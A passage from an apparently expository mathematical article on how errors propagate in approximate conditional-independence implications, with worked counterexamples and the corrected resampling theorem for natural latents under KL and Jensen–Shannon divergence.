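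The hidden-coin model violates all these conditions. Learning that one bit is 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that any other bit is 1 from 0.18 to 0.82, so the largest eigenvalue in the spectral condition is 0.64(n − 1) even before any variables are fixed. Marton's matrix has an equally large norm. If n = 100 and the 99 bits other than Xᵢ contain 50 ones and 49 zeros, changing a single 1 to 0 reverses the majority and lowers the probability that Xᵢ is 1 from 0.82 to 0.18. The pairwise premises do not capture this influence because they average over the strings that occur, and the other 99 bits are split this evenly less than once in 10²² draws.

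### From constant to exponential growth

Physicists' models of magnets show how C behaves near the threshold between weak dependence and two clearly separated states. In the Curie–Weiss model, each of n two-valued variables tends to agree equally with all the others, and a parameter β sets the strength of this tendency. Caputo, Chen and Parisi (2025) prove in *Factorizations of relative entropy using stochastic localization* that C is at most 1/(1 − β) for β below 1, and at most a constant times √n for β up to and including 1. For β = 0.9, C is therefore at most 10, however many variables there are. At β = 1, C must grow in proportion to √n. Above 1, the variables settle into one of two states, with most of them up or most of them down.

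The Ising model on a sparse graph is similar, except that each variable interacts with at most Δ neighbours. Its threshold is the interaction strength at which, on an infinite tree, variables arbitrarily far away begin to influence the one at the root. Pei (2026), in *Critical and near-critical influence bounds for ferromagnetic Ising models*, proves that at the threshold the total influence of one variable on all n is less than 17√n. C is therefore at most a constant times n^(Δ/(Δ − 2)), which is n³ for Δ = 3 and close to n for large Δ. The growth stays polynomial above the threshold as long as the relative excess is at most of order √(log n / n). The constant in front is e¹⁰⁵, or about 10⁴⁵, so the theorem limits how fast C can grow but gives no usable value for it.

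C can grow exponentially when a model has two well-separated states. Let Q be the hidden-coin model, and let P be the same model with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Since 100 bits practically reveal how the coin landed, the divergence of P from Q is that of the biased coin from the fair one, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is large because most of the bits are ones in 90% of samples from P but in only half of those from Q.

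The conditional distributions hardly differ. Predicting one bit from the other 99 involves inferring how the coin landed, and 99 bits almost determine that whether the prior probability of heads was 50% or 90%. An estimate like the one for the pairwise premises bounds the error of each conditional distribution by 1.54 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ bits. For n = 100, each error is less than 1.7 × 10⁻²² bits and their sum is less than 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ bits, so C is at least 3 × 10¹⁹. As before, each additional bit multiplies this lower bound by nearly 5/3.

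Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*, locate the missing error precisely. Suppose that Q is a mixture of several components, each of which satisfies the inequality with a constant c. Draw a sample from P, ask how likely each component of Q is to have produced it, and average the answers. This gives a set of weights for P, which can be compared with the weights in Q. Combining their results gives

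D(P‖Q) ≤ divergence between the weights + c × (sum of the conditional errors)

In the hidden-coin model, the bits are independent within each component, so c = 1. The divergence of any weights from 50/50 is at most 1 bit, so for every P and every n, the divergence from the hidden-coin model is at most 1 bit more than the sum of the conditional errors. The factor C is still enormous, because those errors can be almost zero while the weights are wrong. With the pairwise premises for joint independence, by contrast, the part of the error not included in the premises' errors grows in proportion to n.

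The same split explains when the Gibbs sampler works. When it starts from a string of ones, it quickly produces strings typical of heads but takes exponentially long to reach those typical of tails. Gay and colleagues show that the sampler is fast if it starts from a random member of a modest set of real samples from Q. Those samples already contain the components in roughly the right proportions, so the sampler only has to correct the errors within each component. The number of samples needed grows with the number of components and the required accuracy, not with n.

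A similar remedy works for testing whether data come from Q. If C is bounded, Blanca and colleagues can test this by checking the conditional distributions of single variables, using a number of queries roughly proportional to n. For mixtures, Gay and colleagues add a test of the component weights on complete samples. Some failures of tensorization are harder to repair. For Ising models on sparse graphs in which neighbouring variables tend to take opposite values, Blanca and colleagues prove that no efficient test of this kind exists beyond the threshold, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. In these models, even finding the most probable configurations is computationally hard, so one can't just list the components and check their weights.

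## Does the number of values each variable can take matter?

Most of the examples so far used single bits, but a variable can also be a word, an image or a file. Two variables that can each take q values can share up to log₂ q bits, so the errors can be larger when q is larger. Whether a larger q also raises the error factor depends on the implication.

If the implication follows from the Shannon inequalities, the number of values each variable can take doesn't matter. Those inequalities involve only the entropies of sets of variables, and so does the linear program that finds λ. For example, (A;B) and (A;C|B) imply (A;C) with a factor of 1 whether the variables are coin tosses or million-bit files. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't depend on the number of values either. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, so each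 batch has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most twice as much, about 0.12 bits.

If a bound holds regardless of how many values each variable can take, it implies that the conclusion's error is at most a fixed multiple of the premises' total error when that total is small. This follows from combining m independent copies of a system, with the m copies of each variable treated as one large variable. Every entropy and every error is multiplied by m, and the number of values per variable grows from q to qᵐ. Suppose that, for any number of values, premise errors summing to 0.001 bits guarantee an error of at most 0.1 bits in the conclusion. If a system's premise errors sum to 0.00001 bits, those of 100 copies sum to 0.001 bits. The conclusion's error is then at most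 0.1 bits for the 100 copies, and so at most 0.001 bits for the single system. The factor of 100 therefore carries over to much smaller errors. If the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' total error instead grows without limit as the premises' errors shrink, any bound must depend on the number of values.

### An implication with no fixed factor

This happens with the four-variable implication that Kenig and Suciu use to show that λ can be infinite. Its premises are (C;D|A), (C;D|B), (A;B) and (B;C|D), and its conclusion is (C;D). They adapted it from Kaced and Romashchenko's *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012).

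Unlike the intersection rule, this implication holds exactly for every distribution. The graph from the previous section, drawn here for the values of B and D, gives a short proof. Let W be the connected piece that contains the actual values of B and D. By the premises (C;D|B) and (B;C|D), C has the same distribution throughout a piece, so C and D are independent given W. Since B alone determines W, and so does D,

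I(C;D) = I(C;W) ≤ I(AC;W) = I(A;W) + I(C;W|A) ≤ I(A;B) + I(C;D|A) = 0

Only the first equality fails to carry over to the approximate case because, as with the intersection rule, a combination of values that almost never occurs can connect two separate pieces of the graph.

The counterexample uses such a combination. A is 1 with probability 2ε, and B is an independent fair coin toss. When A is 0, C is 0 and D copies B. When A is 1, D is 0 and C is the opposite of B:

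| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Three of the premises hold exactly. A and B are independent by construction. Fixing the value of A makes either C or D constant, and so does fixing the value of B. The conclusion fails because C and D are never both 1. C is 1 with probability ε, and D must then be 0, whereas otherwise D is about equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between C and D is therefore about ε bits.

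The remaining premise, (B;C|D), fails by much less. When D is 0, B and C are each 1 with probability about 2ε, but never together. If they were independent, they would both be 1 with probability about 4ε², so the distribution differs from independence only by a term of order ε². The premise's error is about 2.9ε² bits.

| ε | Sum of the premises' errors | Error of the conclusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
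| 0.01 | 0.00029 bits | 0.0098 bits | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 bits | 0.0010 bits | 346 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000000029 bits | 0.00010 bits | 3,465 |

The ratio grows tenfold each time ε shrinks tenfold, so no constant λ works, even though all four variables are binary.

### A bound that grows with the square root of log q

The conclusion's error in the table still goes to zero. An infinite family of inequalities limits how slowly it can do so. Matúš (2007), in *Infinitely many information inequalities*, constructed the family to prove that no finite list of linear inequalities is enough for four or more variables. For this implication, the inequality for each whole number k ≥ 1 is

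I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k+3)/2) I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k+1)/2) I(B;C|D) + (1/k) I(B;D|C)

The first four terms on the right are the errors of the premises. The last one is not, but I(B;D|C) is at most log₂ q if B or D has q values. When the premises' errors sum to δ, the inequality therefore gives

I(C;D) ≤ ((k+3)/2) δ + (log₂ q)/k

If δ is zero, the conclusion's error is at most (log₂ q)/k for every k, so it must be zero. This is another proof of the exact implication, but it needs infinitely many inequalities because each one leaves a small remainder.

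If δ is positive, raising k shrinks the remainder but gives the premises' errors more weight. For single bits and premise errors that sum to 0.0001 bits:

| k | Weighted premise errors | Remainder | Bound on the conclusion's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 bits | 1 bit | 1.0002 bits |
| 10 | 0.00065 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.101 bits |
| 141 | 0.0072 bits | 0.0071 bits | 0.0143 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.050 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.051 bits |

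The case k = 1 is the Zhang–Yeung inequality, which is useless here because two bits can't share more than 1 bit anyway. The best k is about √(2 log₂ q / δ), and it gives

I(C;D) ≤ √(2δ log₂ q) + 3δ/2

Rounding k up to a whole number adds at most δ/2. *Non-linear Information Inequalities* (2008) applies the same optimization to Matúš's family in general and obtains a single quadratic inequality that no finite set of linear inequalities implies.

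The bound is close to the actual error in the counterexample. When ε = 0.001, the bound on the conclusion's error is 0.0024 bits, and the actual error is 0.0010 bits.

### Blocks of many small variables

The implication has only four variables, but each can be a block of n bits. Each block then has alphabet size q = 2ⁿ, so log₂ q = n and the bound becomes √(2δn) + 3δ/2, which grows with the number of bits for fixed δ.

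This growth is unavoidable, as n independent copies of the counterexample show. The premises' errors sum to about 2.9nε² bits and the conclusion's error is about nε bits, which works out at 0.59 × √(δn). That is within a factor of 2.4 of the upper limit for every n. If we lower ε as n grows, so that the premises' errors always sum to 0.0001 bits, the conclusion gets steadily worse:

| Bits in each block | Error of the conclusion for the copies | Upper limit from Matúš's inequalities |
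|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 100 | 0.059 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.59 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 bits | 14 bits |

In practice, the premises' errors may also grow with the size of the blocks. If they sum to 0.0001 bits for each bit in a block, the upper limit on the conclusion's error is about 0.014 bits per bit, whatever the block's size. The increase from 0.0001 to 0.014 then comes only from the square root.

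### An extra term for the joint entropy

Kenig and Suciu prove that other implications have bounds of the same form as Matúš's. For every η > 0, however small, there is a factor λ such that

error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the premises' errors) + η × (joint entropy of all the variables)

For the implication above, Matúš's inequalities allow η = 1/k with λ = (k+3)/2, so λ grows roughly as 1/(2η). If the joint entropy is 1,000 bits and we want the second term to be at most 0.01 bits, then η must be at most 0.00001, which makes λ at least about 50,000.

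They illustrate the need for the second term with a simpler system of three numbers x, y and z, where x and z are not negative and y² ≤ xz. If x is zero, y must be zero as well. But no λ guarantees that y ≤ λx, because x could be 0.001 while z is 1,000 and y is 1. What does hold, for every η > 0, is

y ≤ x/η + ηz/4

The right-hand side is at least √(xz) for every η. Here x is analogous to the error of the premises, y to the error of the conclusion, and z to the joint entropy.

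Kaced and Romashchenko explain the difference geometrically. The polymatroids on a given number of variables form a region with flat sides, and near a flat side the conclusion's error can rise only in proportion to the premises' errors. The entropies of real distributions, together with their limits, form a region that no finite number of flat sides can bound exactly. Near a curved side of this region, that error can rise as the square root of the premises' errors, which is infinitely steep at zero.

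Kenig and Suciu's theorem does not give the rate at which λ grows as η shrinks. Determining that rate requires a family of inequalities like Matúš's for the implication in question, and such families are hard to find. *Information Inequalities for Five Random Variables* (2025) considers a method that derives new inequalities in rounds, each using the results of the last. Even the second round seems infeasible, because the inequalities from the first apply to any five sets of variables and there are too many combinations.

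The theorem requires the exact implication to hold both for the entropies of every distribution and for their limits, which are lists of entropies that distributions can approach but may never reach. Kenig and Suciu think the theorem is unlikely to hold without this condition.

### When q itself matters

Replacing the premise (B;C|D) with (A;B|C) in the four-variable implication makes the error depend much more strongly on the number of values each variable can take. The premises are then (C;D|A), (C;D|B), (A;B) and (A;B|C). If they hold exactly, so does (C;D). This follows from Zhang and Yeung's 1997 proof that I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) whenever (A;B) and (A;B|C) hold.

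Kaced and Romashchenko test the approximate version with a line and a parabola in the plane over the integers modulo an odd prime p. C is a random non-vertical line, and A and B are points drawn independently from C, so they may coincide. D is a random parabola that meets C at exactly A and B, or is tangent to C at that point if they coincide.

The line and the parabola share almost 1 bit of information, because only about half of all lines meet a given parabola and the construction always chooses one that does. But once we know one of the points, every line through it is equally likely, whatever the parabola is. So (C;D|A) and (C;D|B) hold exactly, and (A;B|C) does too, since the points are independent given the line. The only error is in (A;B). Two different points on the line never have the same horizontal coordinate, so A rules out a few possibilities for B, and the two share (log₂ p)/p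 bits.

| p | Entropy of each point | Sum of the premises' errors | Error of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 13 bits | 0.066 bits | 0.990 bits |
| 10,007 | 27 bits | 0.0013 bits | 0.9999 bits |
| 1,000,003 | 40 bits | 0.000020 bits | 0.999999 bits |

A bound of the form √(2δ log₂ q) cannot hold for this implication. In the last row, it would allow an error of only 0.04 bits. To guarantee a small error in the conclusion, the premises' errors must be well below (log₂ p)/p, which shrinks exponentially with the number of bits in each point. For points of 1,000 bits, premise errors of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸ bits can still leave an error of almost 1 bit in the conclusion.

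For any fixed alphabet, the conclusion's error goes to zero as the premises' errors do. If it did not, some sequence of distributions with shrinking premise errors would have a limit that is also a distribution over the same values. The premises would hold exactly in that limit but the conclusion would fail, contradicting the exact implication.

Limiting the entropies instead of the number of values each variable can take is not always enough. Kaced and Romashchenko show this for Zhang and Yeung's rule in a second paper, *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (2012). They keep p fixed at a large value and take many independent copies of the line-and-parabola system. They then replace the copies of A with a compressed version that is almost independent of the copies of B, and scale all the entropies back down. One way to do this is to set every variable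 to a fixed value most of the time and only rarely draw from the large system. As the number of copies grows, the errors of (A;B) and (A;B|C) approach zero and the entropies stay bounded, but I(C;D) still exceeds I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) by almost one bit. The number of possible values grows without limit, although most of them hardly ever occur.

### From probabilities to bits

Rare events with very many possible outcomes also explain why two almost identical distributions can have very different entropies. If the total variation distance between distributions P and Q over q values is t, their entropies satisfy

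|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ t log₂(q − 1) + h(t)

where h(t) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t. *Tight uniform continuity bounds for quantum entropies* (2015) gives this form for t up to 1 − 1/q, beyond which the limit is log₂ q. *Continuity of entropies via integral representations* (2024) credits Fannes with the original, looser inequality and Audenaert and Petz with the sharp one.

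To prove the bound, we draw X from P and Y from Q so that they differ with probability t. Someone who knows Y can learn X in two steps. Finding out whether X and Y differ takes at most h(t) bits on average. If they differ, q − 1 values remain for X, so identifying it takes at most log₂(q − 1) more bits. The entropy of X therefore exceeds that of Y by at most the right-hand side, and the same argument works with X and Y exchanged. Equality holds when Y is constant and X equals Y with probability 1 − t and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other values.

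The 2024 paper improves the bound when Q is spread out. If m is the largest probability of any value under Q and t is small enough, H(P) exceeds H(Q) by at most t log₂(qm − 1) + h(t). For example, if Q has 1,000 values and the largest probability is 0.002, the first term is zero.

The bound extends to conditional independence statements. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) applies it separately to the four entropies in the definition of I(A;B|C). If A, B and C each have q values, this gives a total of at most 8t log₂ q + 4h(t). A direct argument does better. Draw the two systems together so that they differ with probability t, and let a flag record whether they do. Where they agree, they have the same conditional mutual information, and where they differ, it lies between 0 and log₂ q. Conditioning on the flag changes I(A;B|C) by at most h(t) in each system. The two values of I(A;B|C)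 therefore differ by at most

t log₂ q + 2h(t)

where q is the alphabet size of A or B, whichever is smaller.

The earlier pair of files almost reaches this limit. Both files are blank with probability 0.999 and otherwise contain the same 10,000 random bits, so the pair's total variation distance from a pair that is always blank is 0.001. At that distance, the formula gives a limit of 10.02 shared bits, and the files share 10.01.

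If the variables are blocks of n bits, the first term is tn. To guarantee an error of about 0.01 bits for blocks of 1,000 bits, the total variation distance must be at most about 0.00001. A proof that goes through total variation can therefore give a much weaker bound than a direct one. Suppose that (A;B) has an error of 0.0001 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.0059 of one in which A and B are exactly independent. If we derive a conclusion for that second distribution and then return to the first, we can guarantee only that the conclusion's error is at most about 6 bits for blocks of 1,000 bits. A proof from the Shannon inequalities with a factor of 1 would guarantee an error of at most 0.0001 bits.

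When variables can take infinitely many values, a small total variation distance doesn't limit the difference in entropy unless something else limits the rare outcomes. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) does this by limiting the mean. If two variables take values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and neither has a mean above E, their entropies differ by at most h(t) + E × h(t/E), where h is the binary entropy function and t is the total variation distance, up to E/(E + 1). For a mean of at most 1,000 and a distance of 0.001, the bound is 0.033 bits.

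### Tiny mixtures

Rare events can also change a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee assumes that two agents make exactly the same predictions about the observables. In practice, two agents might agree only approximately, and KL divergence is an obvious way to measure how much their predictions differ. But mixing a tiny probability of something very different into one agent's predictions can change the latent almost completely while adding a negligible amount of KL divergence.

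Suppose the observables are two files. The first agent expects both to start with the same random header of 100 bits, followed by a million random bits that are independent between the files. The header is then a natural latent, because each file determines it and the files are independent given it. The second agent makes the same predictions, except that it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the header being all zeros and both files containing the same million random bits.

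The second agent gives every outcome at least 0.999 times the probability the first does. The KL divergence of the first agent's distribution from the second's is therefore at most log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits, however long the files are. But for the second agent, the header no longer makes the files independent, because given the header they still share about 1,000 bits on average, a thousandth of a million. A latent that satisfies both conditions now has to include the million shared bits whenever they occur. Its entropy is about 1,100 bits, 1,000 of which come from an event that the first agent considers practically impossible.

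Doubling the length of the files would double the change in the latent without raising the limit on the divergence. So no fixed factor can turn a small KL divergence between the agents' predictions into a guarantee about their latents in bits. A guarantee based on total variation distance would need a factor of log₂ q. For these files, keeping the change in any conditional mutual information to about 0.01 bits would require a distance of about one in a hundred million.

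How much this matters depends on what the latent is used for. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the two agents' latents carry the same information, the header, so an agent that wants to be understood most of the time loses little. But an agent that has to transmit the full latent needs, on average, eleven times as many bits.

Rare outcomes can invalidate a bound even when they carry very little information. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* considers two observables that contain nearly the same information about a latent, and replaces the latent with a new one drawn using only one of the observables. The post's original proof claimed that this increases the error, measured as a KL divergence, by a factor of at most 9. Two readers then found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample with a factor above 10. Further counterexamples, including one with outcomes whose probabilities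 are around 10⁻⁹⁰, showed that the factor has no upper limit.

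## Does the answer depend on how error is measured?

So far, the error of a statement or a graph has been a KL divergence, which can be large because of outcomes that rarely occur. Three other measures of the difference between distributions P and Q never exceed 1: the total variation distance, which earlier sections used, and two introduced here.

- The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)). The sum is the overlap of P and Q. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when no outcome is possible under both.
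- The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2. It equals ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

Lorell (2025) notes in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the JS divergence is also a mutual information. If a fair coin decides whether a sample comes from P or from Q, the JS divergence is the number of bits the sample carries about the coin. In bits, it is between one and two times the squared Hellinger distance, so the two measures behave alike.

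A proof about many variables may need to add up small errors in two ways, over the variables and over successive changes to the distribution:

| Measure | Total for n independent variables | Total after L changes of size ε each |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Exactly the sum | No limit |
| Total variation distance | At most the sum | At most Lε |
| Squared Hellinger distance | At most the sum | At most L²ε |
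| JS divergence | At most the sum | At most L²ε |

### Adding errors over variables

All four measures pass the test in the middle column, but their sums are not equally useful. Compare 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time with 10,000 tosses of a fair coin:

| Measure | Difference per toss | Sum | Resulting limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 10 | None |
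| KL divergence | 0.0000029 bits | 0.029 bits | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| JS divergence | 0.00000072 bits | 0.0072 bits | 0.12 |

The true total variation distance between the two sequences is 0.080. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses until it gets close to 1, so adding the distances of single tosses overestimates it by a factor that also grows with the square root. The other three measures behave like squared distances, and their sums grow at the right rate. The limits in the last column come from Pinsker's inequality for KL divergence and, for the other two, from the bound that total variation distance is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance.

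Daskalakis and Pan proved in 2017 that if two distributions P and Q fit the same Bayes net, the squared Hellinger distance between them is at most a sum with one term per variable, even when the variables are dependent. Each term compares only P's and Q's joint distributions of that variable and its parents. For a net of 1,000 variables with at most two parents each, the bound needs 1,000 comparisons of at most three variables instead of one comparison of all 1,000.

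A short proof adds the variables one at a time, parents before children. Let C be the new variable, B its parents and A the other variables already in place. For a given value of B, let α be the overlap of P's and Q's distributions of A, and β the overlap of their distributions of C. Since A and C are independent given B, the overlap for the two together is αβ. This is at least α + β − 1, because (1 − α)(1 − β) is never negative. Multiplying by √(P(b)Q(b)) and summing over the values b of B gives

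Hel²(ABC) ≤ Hel²(AB) + Hel²(BC) − Hel²(B)

where Hel²(AB) is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q on the variables A and B alone. Each new variable therefore adds at most the distance on itself and its parents.

The same relation is an equality for KL divergence and again an inequality for JS divergence. The JS inequality has a short proof using the coin Z, whose flip determines whether we sample from P or Q. Adding C increases the divergence by I(Z;C|AB). Since C is independent of A given B and Z, this increase is at most I(Z;C|B), which equals JS(BC) − JS(B).

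All three results need both distributions to fit the graph. For example, in a graph with no arrows, each term compares the two distributions on a single variable. If one distribution is independent fair bits and the other is random bits constrained to have an even number of ones, every term is zero, so the sum is zero even though the distributions differ. This can happen because the constrained bits aren't independent, so their distribution doesn't fit the graph.

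### Adding errors over steps

KL divergence fails the other test because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Let P, Q and R give some rare event the probabilities one in a thousand, one in a million and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The divergence of P from Q is 0.0085 bits and that of Q from R is 0.010 bits, but the divergence of P from R is 9.99 bits. The event is too rare under Q for the tiny probability R gives it to add much to the divergence, but it is a thousand times as likely under P. With suitable probabilities, the divergence of P from R can exceed the sum of the other two by any factor.

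Total variation distance, Hellinger distance and the square root of the JS divergence all satisfy the triangle inequality. If each of L steps has a JS divergence of at most ε, the square roots add up to at most L√ε, so the JS divergence between the first and last distributions is at most L²ε. Sometimes it does grow with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a coin's probability of heads rises from 50% to 60% in ten steps of one percentage point, each step has a JS divergence of 0.000072 to 0.000075 bits, and the divergence between the first coin and the last is 0.0073 bits, about 100 times as large.

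Geometry explains why errors add differently over variables and over steps. If we represent each distribution by the list of square roots of its probabilities, the Hellinger distance between two distributions is proportional to the straight-line distance between their lists. Small changes to different independent variables are almost at right angles, so their squared lengths add, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Successive steps can all point in the same direction, and then the lengths themselves add.

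Most of the proofs in earlier sections don't need a triangle inequality, because every step is about the same distribution. A proof needs one when it switches to a different distribution partway through, and this caused problems in the theory of natural latents.

### The resampling claim

The failed theorem at the end of the previous section comes from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025. It applies to a latent Λ and two observables X₁ and X₂ for which I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) are both at most ε. A new latent Λ′ is sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₂, so it is exactly independent of X₁ given X₂. The claimed bound was I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≤ 9ε.

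Their proof had three steps:

1. Hide the latent most of the time, by replacing it with a blank symbol except with a small probability z. This multiplies every error by z and leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it is enough to prove the bound for very small errors.
2. When two distributions are very close, their KL divergence is almost exactly proportional to their squared Hellinger distance, so prove the bound for that distance instead.
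3. Go from the distribution of Λ′ to the nearest relevant one in which the second condition holds, in three moves of length at most √ε each. By the triangle inequality the whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step fails. The approximation only works if the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities is close to 1, and hiding the latent doesn't change that ratio. If an outcome has probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.2 under the other, setting z to 0.001 makes these 0.0001 and 0.0002. The Hellinger distance is now tiny, but one probability is still twice the other.

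One of the people who found the counterexample spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before believing it, and they switched to exact symbolic arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical search and had attributed them to rounding errors. Apart from those cases, their search had suggested a maximum factor of about 8.

Two warning lights give a simpler counterexample, worked out here, in which the factor is unbounded. With probability w both lights are on, with probability w only the second is on, and otherwise both are off. The latent records whether the first light is on. The first light determines the latent, so one of the two errors is zero. When the second light is on, the latent is equally likely to have either value, so the other error is 2w bits.

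Resampling from the second light means tossing a fair coin whenever that light is on. With probability w/2, the first light is off but the new latent has the value "on". Someone who sees only that the first light is off gives this value a probability of about w/2. Someone who also sees that the second light is on gives it ½. KL divergence charges the logarithm of the ratio, so the error of the new latent is about (w/2)(log₂(1/w) + 0.44) bits:

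| w | Sum of the original errors | Error after resampling | Ratio in KL | Ratio in JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.002 bits | 0.0052 bits | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ bits | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ bits | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² bits | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ bits | 10.1 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ bits | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ bits | 75 | 0.90 |

The ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/w and doesn't pass 9 until w is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so an ordinary numerical search could easily miss it. The original theorem requires every combination of values to have a positive probability, but the example can meet that requirement with hardly any change in the errors if the missing combinations are given probabilities far smaller than w. The mediation condition holds exactly here because the latent determines the first light, so it doesn't limit the ratio either.

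In this example, resampling from the first light, which leaves the latent unchanged, would avoid the problem. Adding an independent second pair of lights with the roles reversed rules out this fix too.

A reader's comment on Lorell's later post suggests the same cause. The assumption averages over the original distribution, which gives the troublesome outcome little or no weight, while the conclusion averages over the resampled distribution, which gives it more. In the example, the original latent is never "on" while the first light is off, so the premises don't limit how badly the first light predicts that case.

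### A version that holds for Jensen–Shannon divergence

Lorell published a replacement on 31 October 2025, with every error measured as a JS divergence. Let ε₁ be the error in assuming that X₁ alone is enough to predict Λ, ε₂ the same error for X₂, and ε_med the error in assuming that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. If the new latent comes from the distribution of Λ given X₁, then its own errors satisfy

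- new ε₁ = 0
- new ε₂ ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²
- new ε_med ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)²

If the original errors all equal ε, each of the last two bounds is 9ε, with the same factor of 9 that the failed proof had given for KL divergence. Lorell also derives a simpler but weaker bound of 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med) on every new error.

The proof uses the same geometry as before but no approximation. P is the original distribution, Q is the result of resampling P's latent from X₁, and S is the result of resampling it from X₂ instead. P is √ε₁ from Q and √ε₂ from S, so Q and S are at most √ε₁ + √ε₂ apart. To measure the new ε₂, we need the distance from Q to R, the result of resampling Q's latent from X₂.

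S and R both result from resampling from X₂, one starting from P and the other from Q. Applying the same random operation to two distributions cannot increase the JS divergence between them, so S and R are at most √ε₁ apart. The route from Q through S to R has length at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂. The proof for mediation similarly goes from Q back to P, then to the distribution in which Λ makes the observables independent, and then to the corresponding distribution for the new latent.

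In the two-lights example, measuring error by JS divergence removes the problem because the new latent's surprising value can add at most one bit per occurrence, however small w is. The original and new errors are both proportional to w, and their ratio stays at 0.90. The theorem allows a ratio of up to 4.

Lorell's theorem covers only two observables, so n does not appear in it. Each observable can be a block of any number of variables, with any number of values, without changing the factors. Measured in bits, JS divergence is never more than 0.7 times the corresponding KL divergence, so premises with small KL errors also have small JS errors and the theorem applies to them. However, its conclusion does not imply a KL bound, as the lights example shows.

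Lorell was unsure whether to move the whole theory to JS divergence, which he found rather ad hoc. One commenter defended KL divergence as the natural choice. It measures the extra loss from predicting or compressing data with the wrong distribution, and the theory assumes that minds look for models that keep this loss low. On that view, a bounded measure leaves out losses that matter. If two files share a million random bits on one day in a thousand, a model that treats them as independent wastes about 1,000 bits a day on average, but its JS divergence from the truth is at most about 0.001 bits.

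### What survives for KL divergence

While looking for a repair, Lorell proved a weaker statement that does hold in KL divergence. With P, Q, S and R as above,

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

So after resampling the latent from one observable and then again from the other, the total divergence from the original distribution is at most the sum of the two original errors. The proof splits the left-hand side exactly:

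D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R)

and D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q), because S and R come from P and Q by the same resampling. For the two lights, resampling first from the second light and then from the first gives a total divergence of about 1.7w bits, below the 2w bits in the premises. This inequality averages over the original distribution P throughout. The claim that failed was about D(Q‖R), which averages over the resampled one.

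Repeating the argument covers any number of resamplings. Each further one adds at most its own original error, so L resamplings with errors of at most ε each move the distribution by at most Lε in KL divergence. The triangle inequality for JS divergence gives a weaker bound of L²ε. However, the KL bound depends on the exact split above, which is specific to this kind of operation. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured a similar rule for factoring a distribution along arbitrary graphs, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples.

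The original claim was also part of a larger proof. A natural latent can be stochastic, meaning that it has some randomness of its own, or deterministic, meaning that the observables fix its value. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) used resampling to argue that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with at most nine times the error. They had relied on this result when they centered their natural latents paper on deterministic latents, and they later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. When the counterexample was found, they estimated more than an 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

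Gillen was more optimistic. In a search over many distributions, he had always found a deterministic latent with at most about twice the error of the best stochastic one. The conclusion turned out to be true despite the false step in the earlier proof. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) proves that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. All the errors are again KL divergences, and the factor doesn't depend on the number of values. Language models helped to find the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

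Commenters soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96. They also showed that it cannot be below 1.948. Another machine-checked proof covers more than two observables, with a bound that depends on their number. These proofs guarantee that a good deterministic latent exists, but they don't make resampling work as a way to find one.

### How far away is the nearest exact distribution?

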